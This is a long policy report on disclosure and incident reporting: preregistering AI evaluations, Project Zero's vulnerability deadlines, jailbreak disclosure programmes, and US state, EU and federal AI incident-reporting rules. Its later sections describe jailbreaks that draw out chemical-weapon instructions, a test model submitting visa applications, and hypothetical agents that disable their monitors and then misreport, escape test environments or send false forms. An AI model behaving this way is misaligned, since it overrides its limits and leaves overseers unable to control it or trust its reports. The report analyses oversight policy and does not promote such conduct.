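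A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities can also publish only the tests that went well. Under a registration rule, it would have to record in advance which version of the model it would test, for what ability, with what tools and over how many attempts. It would also have to state what score would count as dangerous, so that it could not raise the threshold after seeing the result. If no result appeared by the deadline, outsiders would know what to ask for, as they did with Duchesnay.

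AI evaluations would need a stricter registration deadline than drug trials. A drug trial usually takes months and involves patients and doctors, so it is hard to run in secret. A developer can run an AI evaluation in an afternoon on its own computers. If it had 21 days after starting to register, it could repeat the test many times and register only the version with the most reassuring score. The developer would have to register before the first run, and an auditor would need the computer logs to check that there had been no earlier runs.

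An AI evaluation also has no natural endpoint like a drug trial's primary completion date. A model that fails a task may succeed later because an engineer has written better instructions or given it another tool. The plan could fix the number of attempts and require results within 30 days of the last one. Any later attempts would be added to the record. But a developer could still register a weak test that its model was unlikely to pass, then truthfully report a failure. The FDA reviews plans for new drug trials before they begin, and an AI regulator would need a similar power to reject poorly designed tests.

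A one-year deadline would be of little use when developers replace or retrain their models within months, because the results would often describe a model no longer in use. It would make more sense to require results before particular decisions, such as internal deployment or public release. If the developer trained the model further after the test, the developer would have to repeat the evaluation or explain why the old result still applied.

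Engineers also constantly run informal tests, and registering them all would swamp the registry. An exemption for exploratory tests, like the one for phase 1 trials, would solve this. But an alarming ability might first appear in one of those tests, so the duty to report urgent dangers would have to cover them too.

Registration can leak information. Drug companies follow one another's progress through trial registries. Rivals and attackers who saw an entry for a test of a particular kind of cyberattack would learn that the developer thinks its model may be capable of it. The developer could instead give the full plan to the regulator and publish only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the plan. Keeping the plan private would also keep the test questions out of later training data, since a model trained on the questions can score well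 without having the ability.

Drug safety reporting would be easier to adapt to AI. California already gives frontier developers 15 days to report certain incidents. Deciding which of a model's many odd behaviours are worth reporting is harder, but the drug rule's definition of "unexpected" could help. A developer could register the score it expects on each dangerous-capability test, with a margin of error. If the model scored above that range, the developer would have to tell the regulator within days, even if the model had not yet harmed anyone.

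## Software vulnerabilities: private reporting first, publication later

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to steal information or disrupt a system. The maker can usually repair it with a patch, which is seldom true of a drug's side effects, so the safest time to publish depends on when users get the patch. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company or open-source project responsible for the product. The vendor then has a fixed period to release a patch before the finder publishes the technical details.

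The fixed period matters because vendors can be slow without one. For more than a decade, Google's security researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws, according to the FAQ on Google Project Zero's website (2019).

### Project Zero's 90-day deadline

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used products, including those of Google's competitors. It gives every vendor the same deadline. Its *90+30 policy* sets out the rules in force from 2021 to November 2026. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and the team published the details 30 days after the patch so that users had time to install it. If the patch came out on day 47, the team published on day 77.

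If there was no patch by day 90, the team published, unless the vendor could promise a patch within another 14 days. In that case, the team waited until day 120. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

Vendors usually met the deadline. By July 2025 Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch available to users. From February 2015, when the team began offering a 14-day extension, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extra two weeks. The team very rarely gave longer extensions, but it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in the design of computer processors.

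These figures don't show how much the deadline itself sped up repairs, because there is no comparison group of similar flaws that had no deadline. Project Zero reports that one vendor became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates, but it chose these examples itself. Some vendors also put the team's reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so some of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs. Better evidence comes from a 2010 study of patch releases by Ashish Arora and colleagues, which estimated that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw became public. But that estimate measures the effect of publication, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of it.

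Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that attackers gained little from it. A serious attack usually combines several flaws, and the team typically published only one of them. Anyone skilled enough to turn that flaw into a reliable attack could probably have found a different one to use.

### Early notice without technical detail

A patch often passes through several companies before it reaches a phone. A chip maker may fix its driver, the software that lets a phone use the chip, but the phone's manufacturer still has to build the new driver into an update. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, called this delay the "upstream patch gap". In July 2025 the team began a trial to shorten it. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. A phone manufacturer could then ask the chip maker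 about the flaw before the details were published.

Google Project Zero was still adding these notices to its *Reporting Transparency* page in November 2026. One new entry concerns a flaw in Apple's "Image Frameworks" that the team reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

Such a notice gives attackers a little information, because it confirms that a flaw exists. Willis argued that this would not help them, because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. That is probably right for products as heavily studied as Apple's. The argument is weaker for an obscure product that nobody had thought to search for flaws, especially if an attacker could set an AI to work on it cheaply. Willis also conceded that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to vendors that sell directly to users and have no other company to warn. These vendors accounted for a minority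 of the team's reports.

By default, the team refuses requests to share its full reports privately with every affected company, because it has seen such sharing lead to a greater risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who is included. The same problems could affect Kolt and colleagues' plan to circulate AI safety reports among trusted experts and developers.

### How publication affects attacks

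The best evidence on attackers comes from Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They compared flaws made public immediately ("full disclosure") with flaws first reported privately to the vendor or a security company, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. According to Bhattacharya's course notes on the study, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and the researchers matched them to the National Vulnerability Database, a public US list of known flaws.

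Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. It also made a firm more likely, on any given day after a flaw was reported, to suffer its first attack through that flaw. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both methods. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner.

In their summary for LSE Business Review, the two researchers say that this doesn't prove private reporting is better. They think attacks ended sooner because public warnings led firms to protect themselves sooner, leaving attackers with less to gain. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the attackers' behaviour. The alerts also record attempted attacks rather than damage, and an attack in the first week, before most firms have a defence, may do more harm than one a month later.

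An earlier version of the research, Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), also used data from 960 clients of a security company. In that analysis, immediate disclosure slightly reduced the total number of attacks and only slightly increased the share of systems attacked. The result on timing therefore seems more reliable than the result on volume.

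Full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws came out at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may concentrate on busy periods, when security staff must split their effort among many problems. In 2026 AI made such periods much more common.

### Shorter deadlines in response to AI

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced its 90+30 rule. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Attackers can also find flaws faster, so when a flaw sits in a vendor's queue for three months, it is more likely than before that someone else will find it, and that person may be a criminal.

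AI has also removed nearly all the value of withholding a flaw's details for 30 days after a patch. Attackers have always worked out flaws by studying what the vendor changed in a patch. Language models do this so quickly that Silvanovich recommends assuming, as a rough model, that an attack is possible as soon as the patch is out. The delay then hides little from attackers and can give users a false sense of safety.

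Under the new policy, the team publishes a fixed number of days after its report, whether or not there is a patch. The deadline is 90 days at first, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. The policy also removes the 14-day extension. The table shows how long before or after the patch the team would publish for vendors of different speeds.

| Patch released on | Old 90+30 rule | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
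| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 20 | 30 days after | 70 days after | 40 days after | 10 days after |
| Day 47 | 30 days after | 43 days after | 13 days after | 17 days before |
| Day 83 | 30 days after | 7 days after | 23 days before | 53 days before |
| Day 100, with extension | 20 days after | 10 days before | 40 days before | 70 days before |

For now, users whose vendor patches quickly get more time to install the patch than they did under the old rule. If a vendor still took 83 days to release a patch in 2028, its flaws would be public for more than seven weeks before the fix.

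Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate change could hurt users by exposing unfixed flaws while companies were still improving their repair process. They also feared that a very short deadline would make them fix the flaws the team reported before more serious ones from other sources, and that a vendor that saw no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. The team partly accepted these arguments, so it phased the change in over more than a year.

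Project Zero's old defence of publishing unfixed flaws depended on the work needed to turn a report into an attack. If AI does much of that work, the defence is weaker, and a published flaw is more dangerous than it used to be. But keeping the flaw secret is also more dangerous, because attackers are more likely to find it themselves. Whether the new, shorter deadlines help users depends on which danger has grown more, and Silvanovich gives no figures for either. The phased schedule at least lets the team see whether vendors speed up before the deadline drops to 30 days.

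The number of reports was another reason for the policy change. Under the old rule, the team often exchanged several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed. With several new flaws a week, this was becoming unmanageable. The team will still track repairs, but repairs no longer affect the publication date, so software can run most of the process. A government office that receives AI incident reports could face a similar volume.

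Few exceptions remain. A vendor can ask for earlier publication, and Google's separate policy still covers flaws that attackers are already using. A flaw's severity does not change its deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm an attack would do but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw.

### Compulsory reports to governments

Project Zero reports a flaw to the organisation that can fix it. Some governments also require a report to the state, which may have uses for the information other than fixing the flaw.

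China's rule took effect on 1 September 2021. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), written for the law firm Han Kun, describes the duties it imposes. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, repair it promptly, and tell affected customers how to protect themselves. A company that refuses to correct a breach faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 to $70,000.

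Much of the rule resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the vendor has acted, unless the authorities approve, and when they publish they must include a remedy. But the rule also bars them from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. The Chinese government therefore learns of flaws in products used around the world while other governments and foreign customers may have to wait.

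Accounts differ on who has to report. Duan and Xie read the rule as requiring product makers to report within two days and encouraging, but not requiring, independent researchers to report. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the duty as also covering companies that operate networks. USCC's *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes companies and researchers as required to submit every flaw they discover.

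The commission also states that China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, exploits flaws submitted to the government. According to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, a 2023 study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that information from these reports reaches state-sponsored hackers.

The legal duty is plain from the rule's text. Evidence that agencies pass reports to one another makes it likely that hackers use them, but doesn't prove that they used any particular report. To prove that, an investigator would have to match a flaw a company had reported with a later attack, and rule out that the hackers had found the flaw themselves.

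Leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, suggest that unpatched flaws also reach the government through a hacking contest, the Tianfu Cup. Employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security, China's main police agency, for unpatched flaws found at the contest (Insurance Journal, 2025). Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The chats are evidence of official interest in unpatched flaws, but these flaws came from the contest, not from the two-day reports.

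Other governments also have reasons to keep a flaw secret, since their own spies could use it. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the security company Recorded Future, contrasts the Chinese system with the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials weigh a flaw's intelligence or military value against public safety and generally favour disclosure.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower trigger. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report a flaw in their products once they learn that attackers are actively using it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

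While the EU was negotiating the law, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that it would create a store of unpatched flaws visible to many government agencies. Hackers would have a strong reason to break into such a store, and intelligence services might be tempted to use it. The final law partly addresses this objection. It covers only flaws already under attack, so at least one attacker knows about each flaw before the government does. The national team that receives a report can also delay sharing it with other countries if there are security reasons to do so. But a leak could still do a lot of harm, because a flaw is much more dangerous when all attackers know about it than when only one group does.

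A government that receives reports on dangerous AI capabilities would face the same temptation. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department could share a report on a model's ability to break into industrial systems with both the agencies that defend such systems and the agencies that attack them.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

Outsiders also find flaws in AI models. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful answers. A jailbreak is a way round these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that someone who finds one often has no good way to report it. Both have found universal jailbreaks in leading models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

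In August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay researchers for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But researchers have to be accepted onto the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even flaws the company has since fixed. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. In ordinary software security, the finder could publish after a few months and privately warn other affected companies in the meantime.

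Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply. Google lets users flag a bad answer in the product, but the form has no place to explain the method that produced it.

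Researchers also take a legal risk, because testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. The promises that protect people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Developers may also find it safer not to answer a report, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it later.

Developers also rate the severity of each report themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its model withstands attack has a reason to give low ratings. This part of the argument rests mostly on incentives and the experience of people who submit reports, since nobody outside the companies can compare the ratings.

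One newer programme is more open. After the US government cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, the company set up a channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic pays nothing for reports, and the channel covers only Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think pressure on the company explains the channel's openness better than the nature of the risk, because the programme covering weapons of mass destruction has stayed closed.

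They want developers to make some changes at once. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover harmful answers and the full text of the jailbreak, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. Developers would accept reports all year and publish their grading criteria, and ideally researchers could appeal to an independent expert.

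Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports. It would verify the researchers' identities, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would pay rewards with money from developers and publish figures on how many jailbreaks it received and how long each company took to fix them.

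The model for private reporting is the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to vendors and coordinated their fixes since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of flaws in AI systems to the same centre. The tool will be of little use if developers ignore the reports the centre forwards to them.

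Like the EU's store of software flaws, a clearinghouse would attract criminals, because it would hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models in one place. It could also be reluctant to embarrass the developers that fund it. But many researchers would otherwise publish on social media or say nothing, and both seem worse than a well-guarded clearinghouse.

Google objects that jailbreaks don't suit this kind of programme, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, the period before publication could be short. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install an update. The proposal does not set a number of days, which would be hard to do before there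 are good data on how long fixes take.

### Dangerous abilities that have no patch

Blocking a jailbreak leaves the dangerous ability inside the model, where another jailbreak may reach it. Often there is no fix for the ability itself that publication could wait for. For example, a test might show that a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it, but one that has released the weights can't recall or change other people's copies. Rival developers may also soon build models with the same ability.

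Publishing the details of such a test after 90 days would be about as dangerous as publishing them on the first day. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is a little easier to handle, since users can switch to another method, but the switch can take years. Defences against a virus would have to come from outside the model, for example from companies that make DNA to order and can refuse suspicious requests. These companies would need to know which orders to look for long before the public saw the test, and the right publication date, if there was one, would depend on how quickly they could act.

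## Laws that require frontier AI companies to report incidents

A developer can tell the authorities quickly about a serious incident, even if it can't repair a dangerous model. California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to do so since 1 January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. The European Union sets deadlines that depend on the type of harm. In October 2026 the White House told AI companies to report incidents immediately, but it named no penalty for those that don't.

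The three state laws use almost the same thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's safety duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
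| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
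| Content | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Root cause, chain of events, corrective measures |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Office may share reports with other government bodies | Exempt from public-records requests | The AI Act's duties of confidentiality |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines under the AI Act |
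| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Code from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

Law firms differ slightly on New York's fines. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* gives $1 million and $3 million as maximums, reduced from $10 million and $30 million in the original Act. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* gives $1 million as the minimum for a first violation. Cooley's reading seems more likely, because the new amounts replaced earlier maximums. The Illinois figures come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text in May. The governor signed the bill on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

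Every frontier developer must report incidents, but California can fine only large developers for failing to report, and the Illinois amendment also limits fines to large developers. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official text of SB 315, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. New York's list is the same, and the summary of California's law by Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, matches it:

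- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

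The injury condition excludes some of the events regulators would most want to hear about. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, it could run the model without the developer's safeguards, but the developer would not have to report the theft under the weights clause until someone got hurt. The developer would then have to connect the injury to the theft, though the injury might happen months later and in another country.

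An agent could escape from its test environment and run on rented servers for a week without triggering the loss-of-control clause if it injured nobody. The Illinois Act does not define loss of control, so developers have to decide for themselves whether an agent that ignored one instruction, for example, was out of control.

Financial damage can count only under the catastrophic-risk clause. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a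 person did it.

Harm from a catastrophic risk that has "materialised" most naturally means harm on a catastrophic scale. The clause arguably also covers smaller harm from a danger that might have grown much larger, but a company that would rather not report is unlikely to read it that way. An autonomous cyberattack that cost a group of hospitals $300 million and injured nobody would probably not qualify. Under the Illinois amendment, a fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

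### Deception by a model

The deception clause is the only one that requires no harm, so it comes closest to covering near misses. But the model has to deceive the developer in a way that undermines the developer's controls or monitoring. Lying to a customer or a government website doesn't count. The clause also wouldn't cover an agent that openly worked around a block and recorded this in its log, because the agent deceived no one.

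The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and whether it does is largely a matter of judgement. Suppose an agent working on ordinary software switches off a monitor to finish faster, then reports that the monitor is still running. One engineer might treat this as a shortcut with no wider importance, while another might argue that the same model could hide a cyberattack in the same way. The developer decides which view is right before any official learns of the event.

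The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit this kind of deception. If a model deceived its developer during a test of its coding ability, the developer would still have to report the event, provided it met the other conditions.

The Illinois Act doesn't give a reason for the exclusion, but there are good ones. Testers deliberately put models in situations that tempt them to deceive, and a model that deceives in a test may pose no immediate danger. If every such result started a 72-hour deadline, regulators would receive many reports of staged events. The developers that tested hardest would also have the most to report, a disincentive to testing that Kolt and colleagues warned about.

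Exempting tests designed to elicit deception has a drawback, because these tests often give the earliest evidence that a model will deceive its developer. The state may receive some of that evidence in the periodic risk summaries that the same laws require from large developers, but not within 72 hours. A developer could also try to describe an ordinary test afterwards as one designed to elicit deception. A test plan written before the first run would make that harder.

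### When the deadline starts

California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York's deadline starts either at that same point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

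The difference matters when a company wants to finish an internal investigation before reporting an incident. Suppose engineers find strange entries in a log on 1 March, have enough facts for a reasonable belief on 4 March, and finish investigating on 11 March. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by 7 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, which would give it until 26 March.

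The 24-hour deadline also has a gap. A developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury only if the risk comes from an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. If thieves stole a model's weights and threatened to use them against a hospital, the deadline probably wouldn't apply, because the theft would not yet have injured anyone. The deadline is more useful when harm has already begun and may continue, or when a model has deceived its developer in a way that endangers people.

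A state report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. On the state's form, the company also indicates whether the incident involved internal use of a model. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, lists the same items for New York. A company that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

That is enough for a first report written within three days, but the state laws set no deadline for a fuller one.

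### The EU's deadlines by type of harm

The EU asks for more information over a longer period. Its AI Act applies to every company whose models pass the computing threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which explains one way to comply. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies by other adequate means.

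Under the Code, a company has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights. It has 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A power cut has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, possibly because a failure in infrastructure can spread while officials wait, whereas it may take time to establish whether a model contributed to someone's death. But a death may also be the first of several, and the state laws allow only 24 hours to report an incident that still threatens someone's life.

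If the incident remains unresolved, the company must send further reports at least every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it. Kodama and Chen list what the reports must cover: the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns the company found when monitoring its model in use, and the corrective measures it took or recommends. The company must keep its documentation for at least five years. These reports are much more useful than state reports to an overseer trying to prevent the next incident, but they are also more sensitive, because an account of the root cause may show an attacker which safeguard failed.

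The EU's and the American states' reporting rules have different gaps. A European regulator should hear within five days if someone steals a model's weights, even if the thief hasn't used them. But the Code's list doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer without causing a breach or serious harm. A developer operating in both places would have to report the theft to the EU and the deception to the states, and officials in either place might not hear about both.

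### The White House order of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". They acted after Anthropic told the government that a test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement. None of the state laws would clearly have required Anthropic to report the applications, because nobody was injured and the model does not appear to have deceived Anthropic.

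The order goes further than the state laws in some ways. It covers all AI companies, not just frontier developers, and sets no minimum level of harm. It also requires companies to repair any damage and work with the people affected to prevent a repeat. The task force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public".

But the statement doesn't define an incident, specify what a report should contain, or cite a law that gives the task force the power to require one. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement also left unclear how the government would enforce the order or what penalties a company would face. The leaders called notification "not optional" and referred to a memorandum of understanding that AI companies had signed with President Trump. Trump has called the memorandum "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force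 starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The order may still influence what companies do. One of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and another, Emil Michael, is an undersecretary at the Pentagon. A company that wants government contracts, or wants to avoid an investigation, has reason to comply even with a demand that a court might not enforce. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the order a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

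It also partly addressed a known gap. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration's framework for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models.

On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan reported that Michael would build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks but, according to the White House, did not discuss new laws or rules. Until the system exists, a company that wants to obey the order has to decide for itself which events to report and to whom.

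Congress could create a firmer duty, but neither the AI Incident Reporting Act nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by December 2026. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The state laws already let developers choose to follow a future federal rule instead of the state's reporting rules, if the state's agency designates it as equivalent. A developer that did so might not have to report to California at all, but it would have to send New York copies of its federal reports. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

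A company that chose this option would violate state law if it failed to follow the federal standard. A state can designate guidance as well as binding rules, so even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable against companies that opted into it. The October order is probably too vague to qualify, because it gives almost none of the details a state would need to compare. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, which could remove the state duties before a federal duty replaces them.

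### Control incidents and near misses

A week after the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published definitions that the order lacked. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described the agencies' guidance as the government's most detailed on securing the isolated environments where developers test models.

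The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator set to limit its task or keep it under human oversight. The rules can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator didn't foresee and specifically forbid it. The event can happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

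The agencies do not count an event as a control incident if the agent was following an attacker's instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page it read. Because the agent was under someone's direction, it was not the primary cause, even if the damage is the same. The term "control incident" covers problems that originate with the AI, while "cybersecurity incident" covers those that target a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being instructed to. A control incident can also involve no hacking, as when an AI makes a payment or moves a machine without authorisation.

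A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies also count events that the developer's own safeguards stopped, which the House's AI Incident Reporting Act does not. Counting these events helps a company learn more about which safeguards work and how often AI agents test them. But if companies had to report them all, there would be far more than a government office could read one by one.

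The following invented cases show how differently the rules work.

| Event | State laws | EU Code of Practice | Federal guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days | Not a control incident, because people did it |
| An agent secretly disables its monitor during routine coding | Report if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk | No category, unless it causes a breach or serious harm | Control incident |
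| An agent sends false forms to an outside website without instruction | No report | Probably no report | Control incident, if significant |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment, and a filter stops it | No report | No report | At least a near miss |
| Testers tell an agent to deceive its monitor, and it does | No report | No report | Not a control incident, because the testers instructed it |

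The guidance covers the most cases but creates no duty to report any of them. Its last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It also recommends that companies agree in advance on how to score severity and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so two companies could still rate the same event very differently. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also listed sharing incident information and dividing responsibility between developers and users among the areas that need more work.

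### Candour and liability

Within 72 hours, a company's staff have to explain why an incident meets a legal definition that involves death, catastrophe or deception, and that explanation could help someone who later sues the company. Even if the report is exempt from public-records requests, a court can generally still order the company to hand over its own documents.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar the use of a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, but the reporting provisions in California and Illinois do not. The Illinois amendment states that the state's Act does not limit rights or remedies under other laws. It gives injured people no right to sue under that Act, and IRMI describes the same limit in New York. Injured people could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

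When New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act, she sought to soften the threat of liability by letting companies distinguish what was within their control from what other parties controlled, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. That distinction would help a developer whose customer had removed a safeguard, but it would do little for one whose own agent had caused the harm.

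Liability can outweigh the fines for not reporting. Suppose a report would cost a company *L* in legal claims. If the company stays silent, there is a chance *q* that the incident comes out anyway, and the company then pays *L* plus a fine *F*. Staying silent is cheaper on average whenever *q*(*L* + *F*) is less than *L*.

If *L* is $20 million and *F* is California's maximum of $1 million, staying silent is cheaper unless the chance of exposure is above about 95%. If a ban on using the report as evidence cut the expected cost of reporting to $10 million, but exposure after silence still cost $21 million, reporting would be cheaper once the chance of exposure passed about 48%. Larger fines could have a greater effect. Under the House bill's maximum of $2 million a day, a company that reported 30 days late could be fined $60 million. Reporting would then be cheaper once the chance of exposure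 passed 25%, even without any protection for the report.

These figures are invented, and they leave out a company's reputation, its relations with the government and the conscience of its staff. But they suggest that a $1 million fine will rarely decide whether a company reports a serious incident, and that the chance of exposure matters much more.

That chance may be low. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. New York's original Act also protected such employees, but the amendments removed those protections. In all three states, members of the public can also report incidents. Officials in California and Illinois must review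 reports from developers but may ignore those from the public.

Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors each year from 2028. The auditors will check compliance with the part of the Act that covers a developer's published safety framework, including how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The duty to report incidents is in a different part, but an audit could still expose an unreported incident because auditors will have access to the internal material they need.

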